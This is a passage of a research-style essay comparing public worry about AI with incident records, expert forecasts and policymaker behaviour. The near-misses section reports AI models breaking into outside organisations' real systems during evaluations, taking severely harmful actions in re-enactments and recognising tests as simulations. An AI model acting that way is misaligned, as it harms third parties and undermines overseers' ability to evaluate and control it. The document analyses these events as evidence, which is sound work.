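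Trust seems to matter most for worry about jobs. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) describes studies from southern Europe and Latin America in which fear of losing jobs to AI was especially strong in places where trust was low. This fits the expressive view, but people who don't trust their government may also have good reason to expect little help from it if they lose their jobs.

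None of these regressions includes a measure of whether AI has ever harmed the respondent, so they can't show that values matter more than harm. They also don't track the same people over time. Distrust may make people worry about AI, or a bad experience with AI may make them distrust the companies behind it.

### Worry that does follow exposure

Some people worry about specific uses of AI rather than about AI in general. Sippy and colleagues found that 57% of Black respondents were concerned about police use of facial recognition, compared with 39% of the public. There is growing evidence that the technology is biased against ethnic minorities. Broad unease about technology or authority would not explain the difference well, because Black and Asian respondents were more likely than others to see benefits in mental health chatbots and in large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT.

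Political values affect how people judge some uses of AI. On a scale from −3 to +3, where a positive score means benefits outweigh concerns, people with authoritarian views rated police facial recognition 1.6 and people with libertarian views rated it 0.7. Both groups rated AI that looks for cancer 1.4. Values seem to matter most where AI gives the state power over people, although Sippy and colleagues found the statistical relationships fairly weak after accounting for income, age and other characteristics.

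Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the US are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that the share of Americans aged 18 to 29 who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 61% in 2024 to 73% in 2026. Among those aged 50 to 64, it rose only from 69% to 72%. Fear based on the job market might grow fastest among the young, since they are looking for a first job, whereas a general anxiety about change would not obviously do so. Employed Americans' concern about their own job also rose, by nine percentage points between April 2025 and March 2026 in the Quinnipiac polls.

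### Does this view explain too much?

Calling a fear "expressive" can be a polite way to dismiss it, as the left realists accused other criminologists of doing. Jackson, Gray and Farrall accept this criticism and describe fear in high-crime neighbourhoods as an understandable response to crime and disorder. They apply the expressive reading mainly to people in safer places. It would be just as wrong to tell a translator whose clients have left that her worry about AI is really about social change. Even a worry that expresses distrust may be justified if the companies don't deserve trust.

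The opposite danger is that the view lets no evidence count against a fear. If incidents fall and worry doesn't, its supporters can always say that people were worried about something deeper. *The perils of 'uncertainty' for fear of crime research* makes a related criticism of criminologists who explain fear by the uncertainty of modern life. Uncertainty is such a common idea in social science and politics that using it to explain fear remains problematic, and an explanation that applies to everybody can't account for why one person is afraid and their neighbour isn't.

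Supporters of the expressive view can avoid this problem by saying in advance what evidence would count against it. Suppose voice-cloning scams halve over two years while trust in AI companies stays the same. If worry about the scams also halves, it was mostly about the scams, which counts against the expressive view. If worry hardly changes, but then drops after a respected regulator takes charge, that supports the expressive view.

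### Asking when people last worried

Polls on AI still mostly use the kind of question that criminologists found misleading. Verasight's *About one in four Americans worry AI could take their job* (2026) is better than most because it asked about "AI taking your job in 2026", which is personal and limited in time. It found that 23% were concerned, or about a third of those with jobs. But the time limit applies to the job loss, not the worry, so the 23% could include people who had never thought about it until they were asked.

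Two items that ask about frequency and recency could read as follows:

- **Voice cloning.** "In the past four weeks, have you worried that someone might use AI to copy a relative's voice and ask you for money?" People who say yes then answer: "On how many days? The last time, how worried were you? Did you do anything about it, and has that made your life better or worse?"
- **Jobs, for people in work.** "When did you last worry that your employer might replace you with AI: in the past week, the past month, the past year, longer ago or never?" Those who choose the past week or month then answer: "On how many days in the past month? The last time, how worried were you?"

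Suppose 30% of workers say they are concerned about their job, but only 6% have worried about it in the past week. If most of that 6% work in call centres and translation agencies, their fear probably comes from what is happening at work. Many of the other 24% were probably giving their view of what AI will do to the country, so pollsters should still ask them about that in a separate question.

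## The view that past incidents cannot measure risks still to come

Incident databases record events that have happened or are alleged to have happened, but some of what people fear from AI has not happened. Nobody has used AI to cause a pandemic, for example, and no AI system has escaped human control and killed thousands of people. If such events are possible, people who judged every risk correctly could still be more worried than the record alone would justify, even if the databases missed nothing.

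### What four quiet years show

General-purpose chatbots have been in wide use for about four years without a catastrophe, but this is only limited evidence that they are safe. Medical researchers face the same problem when a new drug harms nobody in a trial, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends a shortcut called the rule of three. If none of *n* patients suffers a side effect, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is 3/*n*. If none of 300 patients develops liver failure, for example, the true risk could still be as high as one in 100.

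The rule works for years too. If catastrophes happen independently at an average rate of *r* a year, the chance of none in *t* years is e^(−rt). The highest rate compatible with a quiet record is the one that makes this chance 5%:

e^(−rt) = 0.05, so r ≈ 3/t

After four years without an AI catastrophe, the 95% upper limit on the rate of catastrophes is 0.75 a year. Even if AI caused an average of three catastrophes every four years, there would still be a one-in-twenty chance of having seen none so far. Lowering the limit to one a century would take 300 years without a catastrophe.

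Counting users instead of years gives the same limit. If a billion people had used chatbots throughout the four years, the limit would be three catastrophes per four billion person-years, which for a billion users is still 0.75 a year.

But 0.75 is only an upper limit, and a rate of zero fits the record just as well. The same calculation gives the same limit for catastrophes caused by an electric toothbrush that went on sale four years ago. People don't fear the toothbrush because they can't think of a way for it to kill a million people. A record without catastrophes doesn't rule out an AI catastrophe, but the reasons to fear one have to come from elsewhere.

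A lack of reported harm is also stronger evidence of safety when more people would have noticed the harm. *Missing data as data* gives the example of a city where 99% of residents report no burglaries, which is much better evidence that none occurred than the same answer from 10%. Everyone would notice a million sudden deaths, but a slow catastrophe, such as a gradual loss of democratic control, could be under way without any agreement that it had begun.

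### When a few events do most of the damage

A short record is also misleading when a few rare events cause most of the losses. Suppose AI errors kill ten people every year, and an AI disaster kills 100,000 about once a century. The long-run average is 1,010 deaths a year. But about 96% of four-year periods contain no disaster, and researchers who studied one of them would estimate an average of ten. If the period did include a disaster, they would estimate about 25,000.

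*On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (2015) estimates that the true average death toll of wars is up to almost three times the average for past wars, depending on the minimum size of war counted.

Terrorism is a closer comparison, because fear and policy there also depend heavily on rare, extreme events. *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events* (Clauset and Woodard, 2013) analysed 13,274 deadly attacks from 1968 to 2007. More than nine in ten attacks in the last decade of that period killed fewer than ten people. The attack on New York on 11 September 2001 killed 2,749, and the next largest in the data killed about 500. A government that planned for the typical attack in August 2001 would have been unprepared for one of that size, despite having plenty of data.

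Clauset and Woodard removed the New York attack from the data and used the remaining attacks to estimate the probability of one that size. They fitted several mathematical curves to the larger attacks. On one of these curves, an attack ten times as deadly is about 25 times as rare, so huge attacks are rare but plausible. Depending on the curve, they estimated an 11 to 35% chance of at least one attack as large as New York's over the 40 years. Data that stopped in 1998 gave similar results, so the smaller attacks could have been used to estimate the risk of a much larger one before it happened.

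Small AI incidents probably can't be used in the same way to estimate the risk of large ones. The method assumes that one stable process produces attacks of all sizes. A bombing that kills five people and one that kills 500 may differ mainly in the size of the bomb and the crowd, but a voice-cloning scam is not a small version of an AI-designed pandemic, so even data on thousands of scams would be almost no help in estimating the risk of such a pandemic.

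The way people express a rare risk also affects how frightening it sounds. *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"* (2013) points out that a probability of 11 to 35% over 40 years is roughly one in 100,000 a day. The first figure sounds ominous and the second harmless. Laws aimed at catastrophic AI harm, such as New York's RAISE Act, make sense when the risk is stated over decades but look excessive when it is stated per day.

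### When the risk itself is changing

Even a long record would be a poor guide to future risk if AI were becoming more dangerous. Suppose the expected number of catastrophes was 0.01 in the first year of chatbots and doubles every year. There would have been an 86% chance of getting through the first four years without a catastrophe, but a 91% chance of at least one in the next four.

Experts expect the risk of an AI catastrophe to depend on how capable AI becomes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey from May and June 2026 that asked about an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median expert put the chance of this happening by 2100 at 2% if AI progress to 2030 is slow, and at 10% if it is rapid. In the slow scenario AI is only a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it can match or surpass the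 best humans at mental and physical tasks.

Change can also make a technology safer, as it did with flying. Yet the Flight Safety Foundation's *2025 Safety Report* (2026) warns that even airlines can no longer assume they will be highly reliable just because they were in the past, since traffic is growing faster than the systems that manage it.

### Learning from near misses

Aviation has a way to estimate risk before anyone dies, which is to count near misses:

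expected accidents = near misses × share of near misses that become accidents

On 29 January 2025 an army helicopter and a passenger jet collided near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing 67 people. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air accidents, found that the airport had 944,179 commercial arrivals and departures from October 2021 to December 2024 and no such collision (Michigan Public, 2025). By the rule of three, the true rate of such collisions could have been anything from zero to about 0.9 a year.

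The near misses were much more informative. Airliners and helicopters had come close to each other 15,214 times, or about 13 times a day. In 85 cases they were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet vertically. If one in 100 encounters that close ends in a collision, there would be a collision about every four years on average, or about every 38 years if one in 1,000 does. That range is wide, but either rate would have been a good reason to move the helicopters.

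Regulators had not used the data. According to FlightGlobal, NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy told reporters that the data came from a voluntary reporting system that the Federal Aviation Administration "could have used any time". In *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter*, the board lists the failure to review available data as part of the probable cause. It also recommends an objective definition of a close encounter and a public database of them. Aviation, an industry that AI developers are often told to copy, had no such database.

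AI developers published near misses of their own in 2026. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) came out nine days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, and describes tests in which Claude models also got into outside organisations' real systems. These break-ins count as incidents because they affected real organisations, but they are near misses when used as evidence about catastrophe.

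Anthropic found its first three cases by searching about 141,000 test transcripts in which it believed a model could have reached the internet, a rate of about one in 47,000. After finding a fourth, it widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious, which lowered the rate to about one in 120 million. The lower rate is not very reassuring, because many of the extra transcripts were unrelated to hacking.

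Anthropic's pre-release checks had not revealed misbehaviour this severe. However, the models were running without their usual safeguards and kept to their assigned tasks, and the company considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. In one re-enactment, two newer models took a severely harmful action about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for the worst of the earlier models. That is an improvement, but the re-enactments were simulations, and the newer models' output identified them as simulations before the models acted.

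Near misses can help show whether the danger from AI is rising or falling, but not yet how large it is. Estimating its size would also require knowing how likely a near miss is to become a catastrophe. Two aircraft 200 feet apart are one small error from a collision, whereas a model that breaks into a company's database is many steps from killing a million people, and nobody knows how likely each step is.

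### What experts and the public expect

With no record of such events, researchers have asked people for forecasts. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) summarises a 2023 survey in which 1,321 AI researchers estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control. The median was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. A minority gave very high figures, which raised the mean, so neither number alone shows how widely the researchers disagreed.

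University of Queensland's *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026) describes a study in which 272 experts judged 24 kinds of AI risk over three anonymous rounds. The experts thought 18 of the 24 each had a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if nobody took further action. They thought practical precautions would reduce that number to five. A catastrophe could mean, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or the collapse of democracy and civil rights.

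MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports these probabilities as means, so a few very worried experts may have raised them. They are also hard to believe together. If the 18 risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be 85%. The risks overlap, so the experts' answers don't imply a figure that high, but they are still much more pessimistic than other forecasts. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2050, and a 25% chance that such an event, if it happened, would happen by 2031. Together, these imply only about a 15% chance by 2031.

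The public thought such an event less likely than the experts did. The public's median forecast was 35%, while the median among superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, was 70%. Experts can expect a serious accident and still think AI will do more good than harm, which would explain why they seem much less worried than the public in Pew's polls.

Roy Morgan (2025) found that one in four Australians thought AI presented a risk of human extinction within two decades. People can agree that there is such a risk without thinking extinction is likely, and many AI researchers would also agree that the risk exists.

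Australians also take AI seriously as a security threat. Startup Daily's *Around 3 in every four Australians see AI has a threat* (2025) describes Australian National University surveys in which respondents rated the use of AI to attack people and businesses among the five most serious of 15 threats. Specialists seem to agree. The Strategist's *AI's national-security risks are falling through the gaps* reports that experts rated every AI risk they assessed above terrorist attacks on public transport.

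### Is AI 4,000 times as dangerous as flying?

*Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) reports that 94% of the 933 Australians in a University of Queensland survey expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation. According to Noetel, experts put the risk from AI at least 4,000 times higher than that of commercial aviation, and AI experts put it 30,000 times higher. Michael Noetel, a psychologist, also co-wrote the study of 272 experts.

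His article doesn't show the calculation, but the results of a forecasting tournament held in 2022 reproduce both multiples. Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute report that the median superforecaster saw a 2.13% chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period by 2100, and a 0.38% chance that it would cause extinction. Noetel gives a baseline of 150 airline deaths a year. With eight billion people and 75 years:

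(2.13% × 10% + 0.38%) × 8 billion ÷ 75 ÷ 150 ≈ 4,200

The tournament's AI experts gave estimates of 12% and 3%, which give a multiple of about 29,900. The first calculation also works out to about 1,700 deaths a day, which is consistent with Noetel's comparison to five Dreamliners crashing daily.

The multiple changes a great deal under other reasonable assumptions:

| Assumption | AI deaths as a multiple of airline deaths |
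|---|---|
| Superforecasters, to 2100 | 4,200 |
| The same, with 400 airline deaths a year | 1,600 |
| The same, without the extinction forecast | 1,500 |
| The fifth of superforecasters who best predicted others' forecasts | 1,900 |
| All superforecasters, to 2030 only | 70 |
| Experts surveyed in 2026, to 2030, slow AI progress | 950 |
| Experts surveyed in 2026, to 2030, rapid AI progress | 12,000 |

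The figure of 400 is cautious, because airliner accidents killed more than 400 passengers and crew in 2025, according to Airways. The bottom two rows are probably a little low, because they count only a tenth of humanity dying and leave out extinction.

The 4,200 is an average over 75 years, though Noetel writes that Australians "currently" face this level of risk. The same superforecasters thought the risk before 2030 was far lower. They made those forecasts in 2022, before ChatGPT came out, and the experts surveyed in 2026 were much more worried about the years to 2030.

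All the multiples are well above one, which is hard to avoid because the world's population is so large. Even a one-in-700,000 chance of extinction by 2100 would equal 150 airline deaths a year in expectation, and no forecaster can distinguish that chance from one in seven million.

It is also unclear what the 94% were asking for. Aviation engineers use a limit per hour of flying rather than a worldwide death toll. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) puts this limit at one in a billion per flight-hour for failures that would prevent a safe landing. Nobody has worked out what the equivalent of a flight-hour would be for AI. Respondents also give up nothing by saying they want AI to be as safe as a plane.

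Noetel's questions about trade-offs are more informative because respondents had to weigh safety against other benefits. He reports that 80% would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%. Half would refuse even a 1% risk in exchange for solving climate change and living 20 years longer. The survey supplied those probabilities, so the answers measure how cautious people are, not how likely they think a catastrophe is.

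### What should change people's minds

Critics of these forecasts have a good case. Hadshar and the institute concede that nobody will know for decades which group was more accurate, and that superforecasters' record of accuracy comes mostly from short-range questions about politics and economics. For the long-range questions, the tournament rewarded people for predicting each other's forecasts, because the outcomes were too far off to score. Those who did this best tended to give lower risks, but they may just have known how their colleagues think.

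A single outcome is also weak evidence of whether a forecast was right. Clauset and Woodard forecast a 19 to 46% chance of another attack as deadly as the September 11 attack in New York between 2012 and 2021 if terrorism continued at its 2007 level. No single attack in those years killed that many people, but that was the more likely outcome even if the forecast was right.

A fear that no evidence could lower is also a poor guide to policy. If people treat accidents as evidence of danger but ignore the years without them, their fear can only grow. Years without a catastrophe should count as evidence too. Someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at 10% a year should expect ten years without one only 35% of the time, while someone who puts it at 0.1% should expect them 99% of the time. Ten such years should therefore nearly triple the odds in favour of the lower estimate, but they would barely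 change the odds between 0.1% and 1% a year.

Near misses and short-range forecasts can provide evidence sooner. People who fear a catastrophe should become less worried if outside investigators find that break-ins like those of 2026 become less frequent per test as models become more capable. People who think the fear is exaggerated should become more worried if models carry out such break-ins in ordinary use with their safeguards on. Both groups should check whether any of the 18 catastrophes that the 272 experts thought more than 10% likely has happened by the end of 2030. If none has, the experts who gave the highest probabilities will need to explain why.

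## Do policymakers follow public worry, incidents or something else?

Legislators and officials decide which AI harms governments act on. They could share the public's worries, respond to recorded incidents, or listen mainly to experts and companies. Better evidence on AI harm will change policy only if it reaches the people they listen to, so researchers need to measure policymakers' perceptions separately from the public's.

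### What surveys of policymakers have found

Few surveys have asked policymakers about particular harms, and only two of those below are recent. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* (2026) covers American national security practitioners, and Axios' *Ohio lawmakers use AI, but are unsure how to regulate it* (2026) reports a poll of Ohio legislators. The older surveys include one of legislators from 44 American states, in Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff's *How New Issues Become Polarized*; one of local officials, in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025); and a YouGov poll of British members of Parliament, described in Carter's *What Do MPs Currently Trust AI to Do*.

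| Who answered | When | Sample | What they said about harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| US national security practitioners (Institute for Security and Technology) | April to July 2026 | 111, not random | 72% put hostile misuse of AI among their top three threats; automated disinformation came second |
| Ohio legislators (Axios) | March 2026 | 40 | 10% saw AI mainly as a matter of job displacement |
| British MPs (Carter) | 2023 | Over 100 | 67% were uncomfortable with the spread of AI-generated content, 46% with AI decisions on credit and insurance |
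| US local officials (*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*) | 2022 and 2023 | 524 and 504 | Surveillance came first at 83%, ahead of misinformation at 69% |
| US state legislators (Jacobson and colleagues) | Late 2021 to early 2022 | 129, about 2% of those invited | 73% considered AI's social and ethical risks a major concern |

None of these is a recent, representative survey in which national legislators rank everyday harms. The older three date from before ChatGPT's release or from the first year after it. An even earlier survey of 690 local officials, by Horowitz and Kahn, mostly concerned whether to adopt technologies such as autonomous vehicles. The national security sample is recent but unusual, because 93% of its members had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI, funded that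 survey.

Larger surveys have asked about other things. Axios' *AI use surges among policymakers* (2026) reports that 27% of 2,060 federal policymakers and senior staff surveyed said AI itself informs their perspective on a topic, up from 17% a year earlier. In an older poll of congressional staff, Punchbowl News' *The Canvass*, 63% said the member they worked for thought it important to pass legislation on AI risk, but only 13% expected Congress to regulate AI that year. Knowing exactly what legislators fear would therefore not be enough to predict what laws they pass.

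*Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) compared reports by 18 American state committees on AI with 65 documents from the research literature on AI risk. Eight of the 18 reports mentioned fraud and scams, and nine mentioned AI that works worse for some groups than others. Only three (17%) mentioned cyberattacks, weapons or mass harm, compared with 57% of the research documents. None mentioned AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones, but 48% of the research documents did. The study counted a passing mention the same as a chapter, so these figures don't measure how much each risk worried the committees.

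National security practitioners worry about different dangers. A third of them expected AI to operate beyond human control within ten years, with no way to regain control. Officials' worries seem to depend partly on their jobs, since a defence official has to think about weapons rather than the schools and benefits offices that concern a state committee.

The bills that legislators introduce fit this explanation. The University of Florida Public Utility Center's *Mapping State AI Regulation 2025* (2026) counted 223 state bills on government's own use of AI, 113 on consumer protection, 91 on transparency and labelling, 72 on child safety and 64 on biometrics and deepfakes. Government use of AI is the most common subject, although it is one of the smallest groups among the AIID's recent entries. Jobs, the subject on which public worry most exceeds the incident record, are not among the five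 themes. State legislators can easily change how their own agencies use AI, but they have much less power over whether companies replace workers with AI.

### Who led whom on crime?

The United States imprisoned about 150 people per 100,000 for most of the twentieth century, but by 2000 the rate was roughly five times as high. Scholars have argued for decades about whether politicians made the public afraid of crime or passed harsher laws in response to existing public fear.

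The sociologist Katherine Beckett argued in 1994 that politicians led public concern about crime and drugs. She studied street crime from 1964 to 1974 and drug use in the Reagan and Bush years, using polls to measure how many Americans were concerned about each. She then used regressions to test whether changes in concern were associated with official crime and drug-use figures, media coverage, or what officials had said and done. Concern tended to rise after officials spoke or acted on the issue and, to a lesser extent, after media coverage increased. It did not follow the official figures.

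Enns (2014), in *The U.S. public's support for being tough on crime*, reached the opposite conclusion. He built an index of how punitive the public was from 33 survey questions on subjects such as the death penalty and whether courts were harsh enough. Pollsters had asked these questions a total of 381 times between 1953 and 2010. The index correlated at 0.82 with yearly changes in the incarceration rate, and the relationship held after he accounted for crime, drug use, inequality and the strength of the Republican Party. He estimated that there would have been about 185,000 fewer incarcerations a year if punitiveness had stopped rising in the mid-1970s.

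Enns also found that the public became more punitive before Congress held more hearings on crime. His book *Incarceration Nation* cites internal memos from Richard Nixon's 1968 presidential campaign, which suggest that Nixon talked about crime because polls showed voters cared about it.

Beckett and Enns may both be right, because Beckett measured concern about crime and Enns measured support for harsh punishment. Concern can jump within months when a president gives speeches about crime, while support for long prison sentences changes over decades. Speeches could therefore raise concern without making people more punitive, and politicians might still be responding to punitiveness that had built up over many years. Enns's correlation also doesn't explain why the public became more punitive.

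To tell which explanation fits AI, researchers would need to ask the public the same questions about specific harms every month and record when officials hold hearings, make speeches and introduce bills. They would also need to measure those harms without relying on news coverage. It would support Enns if worry about children's chatbots rose before officials took up the subject, and Beckett if it rose only afterwards while the harm stayed level.

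Timing alone wouldn't show whether policymakers follow public worry or cause it, because one lawsuit could alarm parents and senators in the same week. Comparing two similar neighboring states would be a better test. Suppose one governor campaigns against AI companions for children and the other ignores the issue. Residents of both states see much the same national news, so if worry rose only in the first state, that would be good evidence that the governor caused it.

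AI companies could also be shaping the views of both the public and politicians. King's College London found that nearly six in ten Britons agreed with a 2025 prediction by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. Few people can estimate such a number without help from someone in the industry, though some of those who agreed had presumably reached that view on their own.

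### Politicians' mistakes about their voters

To follow the public, politicians have to know what it thinks. The political scientists David Broockman and Christopher Skovron asked American state politicians to estimate how many of their constituents supported particular policies. In 2014, politicians from both parties greatly overestimated support for conservative positions, and Republican politicians overestimated it most. One probable reason is that Republican citizens were especially likely to contact their legislators. Alexander Hertel-Fernandez, Matto Mildenberger and Leah Stokes later found similar mistakes among senior congressional staff. Staff who relied more on business and conservative groups for information misjudged public opinion more.

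The same could easily happen with AI. Jacobson and colleagues asked state legislators to rank seven groups by how important it is to listen to them on AI policy, and Republicans ranked private companies a standard deviation higher than Democrats did. Migineishvili and colleagues report that 19 of the 35 outsiders who informed New Jersey's AI committee came from industry and three from civic groups. A legislator who mostly hears from companies may conclude that voters are worried about losing the AI race.

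Voters favour regulation more than that legislator would expect. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that 65% of Americans, including majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans, thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. In Britain, Sippy and colleagues found equally high support for regulation on the left and the right. Half of the British public felt that decisions about AI did not represent their views and values, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort* (2025).

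These polls don't show whether politicians have misread their voters on AI or know what voters want and have other reasons for not doing it. Researchers could use Broockman and Skovron's method to find out, by asking legislators what share of their constituents want stricter rules on AI and comparing the answers with polls in the same districts.

### From a Texas school to the Take It Down Act

Some laws seem to start with a single incident. In October 2023, a classmate of Elliston Berry, a 14-year-old at a high school in Aledo, Texas, used AI to turn ordinary photographs of her and her friends into fake nudes and shared them on Snapchat. Her mother spent months trying to get the images removed. They came down soon after the office of Texas senator Ted Cruz contacted the company.

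In June 2024 Cruz and the Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar introduced the Take It Down Act. Congress ran out of time to pass it that year, so the senators reintroduced it in January 2025. The House of Representatives passed it by 409 votes to 2, and President Trump signed it in May 2025.

The text closely matches what went wrong in Aledo:

- Platforms must remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person it shows. Berry's family had waited for months.
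- Publishing such an image without consent is a federal crime, whether it is real or made with AI. The maximum sentence is two years in prison if the victim is an adult and three if the victim is a child.
- The Act doesn't ban the apps that produce fake nudes. The family's long struggle had been with the platform that carried the images.

The Aledo case may have worked as a signal crime, but it can't fully explain the Take It Down Act. Girls at a New Jersey school had a similar experience the same month and also campaigned. Klobuchar had already backed bills against sharing real intimate images without consent. Melania Trump promoted the Act, and large technology companies supported it. The Aledo case explains the Act's timing and 48-hour removal rule better than the near-unanimous vote.

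Legislators also act on AI harms that threaten them personally. The number of states with laws on political deepfakes rose from 21 to 28 in 2025, according to Ballotpedia's *State of Deepfake Legislation 2025 Annual Report* (2025). In an informal poll after one session at a 2024 conference of state legislators, 87% of attendees thought existing laws were inadequate for AI's threat to elections, State Affairs' *NCSL* reports. Politicians are the people most likely to appear in a fake campaign video, so they can imagine being the victim without seeing a case in the news.

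### Jobs, electricity bills and the 2026 midterms

The American elections of November 2026 are a better test of whether politicians follow voters. *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), by the law firm WilmerHale, describes candidates of both parties campaigning on job losses, children's use of chatbots, and electricity bills that they blamed on data centres. *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (Political Wire, 2026) cites a count of 41 local measures about data centres in ten states, nearly all of which went against the industry.

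This list differs from one based on an incident database. Economic harms such as job losses are the smallest group among the AIID's recent entries. A higher electricity bill would hardly qualify as an incident, because it comes from the power that data centres use and not from anything an AI system does to the customer. Scams, the database's largest group, were not among the three main themes.

The candidates' themes match public opinion, and opinion seems to have moved first. In the Quinnipiac poll of March 2026, most Americans already expected AI to reduce job opportunities. In the same month, only a tenth of the Ohio legislators polled saw AI primarily in terms of job displacement. In May, CBS News (2026) found that a majority of Americans still thought AI would take away jobs, as they had for the past year. By autumn, candidates were campaigning on the issue. Enns would predict this order,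 although the Ohio poll is tiny and asked a different question.

Beckett's explanation is also still possible, because politicians and company leaders had talked about AI and jobs well before the campaign. Voters' behaviour is hard to interpret. The AI policy publication Transformer concluded in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that AI probably decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures. Campaign groups funded by the AI industry did badly and groups in favour of safety rules did well, but the Democrats won by wide margins for many reasons.

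Campaign themes show what candidates thought would win votes, but legislation will be a stricter test of whether politicians follow voters. If they do, the Congress that meets in January 2027 should spend more time on jobs, energy costs and children than on catastrophic risk.

### Experts, companies and rival governments

Public opinion and past incidents don't easily explain the laws on frontier AI. California passed SB 53, which requires the biggest developers to publish safety plans and report critical incidents, before any AI catastrophe had happened. Catastrophic risk was also the least effective theme for mobilising the public in message tests by Trippenbach and colleagues.

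Experts had a clearer influence. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill in 2024 and asked a group of academics for advice. Their report, published in June 2025, recommended more transparency and incident reporting, and he signed SB 53 that September. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, while CCIA (2025), a technology trade association, listed it among bills that could stifle innovation and burden developers and users.

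Campaigners also influence policymakers. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that the campaign group ControlAI is working with legislators in several countries on bans on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. *Brits Want to Ban 'Smarter Than Human' AI* (Perrigo, 2025) describes a poll in which the British public wanted far stricter AI rules than its government did. The public may therefore support such bans even if it did not ask for them.

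Two Colorado bills that Jacobson and colleagues studied illustrate how witnesses can affect legislation. In 2021, the state considered a bill on AI in insurance pricing. Ten insurance associations and two chambers of commerce opposed it or wanted major changes, twelve civil rights and consumer groups supported it, and no academics testified. It passed on a party-line vote. In 2022, the state considered restrictions on facial recognition. Six academics testified, all in favour, and only two witnesses opposed the bill. More Republicans voted for it than for the insurance bill. The two bills differ in other ways, so the academics' testimony may not explain the extra Republican votes.

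A trade group for the bail industry was one of the strongest supporters of a 2019 Idaho law on algorithms that estimate how risky it is to release a defendant before trial. Legislators removed a requirement to show that the tools were free of bias, but kept one that opened them to public inspection. The group may have had a good point about secret algorithms, but it also had a commercial motive, because the tools could help replace the bail system from which the industry earns its money.

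Technology companies don't always get the policies they lobby for. They lobbied for a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, but in July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a budget bill.

Rivalry between governments also affects their priorities. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to hold a regular dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). In November, Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen. Trump said they agreed on the need for joint guardrails, and the Chinese account emphasised human control, as Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). The US Treasury secretary said they had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions, but no written statement from the talks included this.

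These subjects are close to the concerns of national security specialists and far from the scams and job losses that worry the public. Of the specialists surveyed, 54% expected AI to raise the risk of escalation between the two countries. Incidents may also have played a part, because OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face two months before the September agreement. The national security survey had closed just before that break-in, and its lead author, Mariami Tkeshelashvili, was sure that the incidents would have influenced the results. Repeating the survey could test this.

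Competition can also make officials accept dangers they recognise. In the same survey, 61% of those who answered both questions put the risk of an AI catastrophe at or above the level they would accept to maintain American leadership in AI.

### Why officials can err in both directions

Hearing from victims can lead officials to exaggerate some harms and overlook others that nobody has described to them. In the national security survey, 87% thought AI could infer sensitive information from public or commercially available data, yet only 6% ranked this among their top three threats. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) suggests that a lack of technical expertise may partly explain this. One respondent complained that policymakers depend on industry and have "no independent capacity for evaluation". However, a respondent could reasonably believe that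 AI can make these inferences and still consider three other threats worse.

Without prevalence data, it is hard to tell which of these judgements are mistakes. The Aledo case showed that classmates could make a sexual deepfake of a girl, but not how common this was. The United States has about 17 million high school students. If one in a thousand had been the subject of a sexual deepfake, there would be 17,000 victims; if one in twenty had, 850,000. Either figure is consistent with what the family told Congress. The first might justify a takedown rule and a few prosecutions, while the second would be a strong argument for acting against the apps themselves.

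Interest groups can make use of uncertainty about how common a harm is. At a hearing on companion chatbots, for example, a bereaved parent may describe a child's death, and a company may reply that such cases are extremely rare among its millions of users. The parent can't show that the case is typical, and the legislators can't check the company's claim. They may side with the parent because the story is so painful, or with the company because it can afford to send economists and lobbyists. People who don't know that a credit-scoring model turned them down are unlikely to testify.

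## What surveys of people harmed through AI have found

Legislators need a count of victims to judge whether a witness's story is typical, and a few surveys now come close to providing one for AI. Most either count people who encountered a harm rather than people who suffered it, or count victims without establishing whether AI was involved.

### Encounters with possible AI harm in Britain

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* reports a survey of 3,513 UK residents that the institute ran with the Alan Turing Institute in October and November 2024. The sample is unusually good because respondents came from a randomly recruited panel, 62% of those invited took part, and interviewers phoned 222 people who didn't use the internet or preferred to talk.

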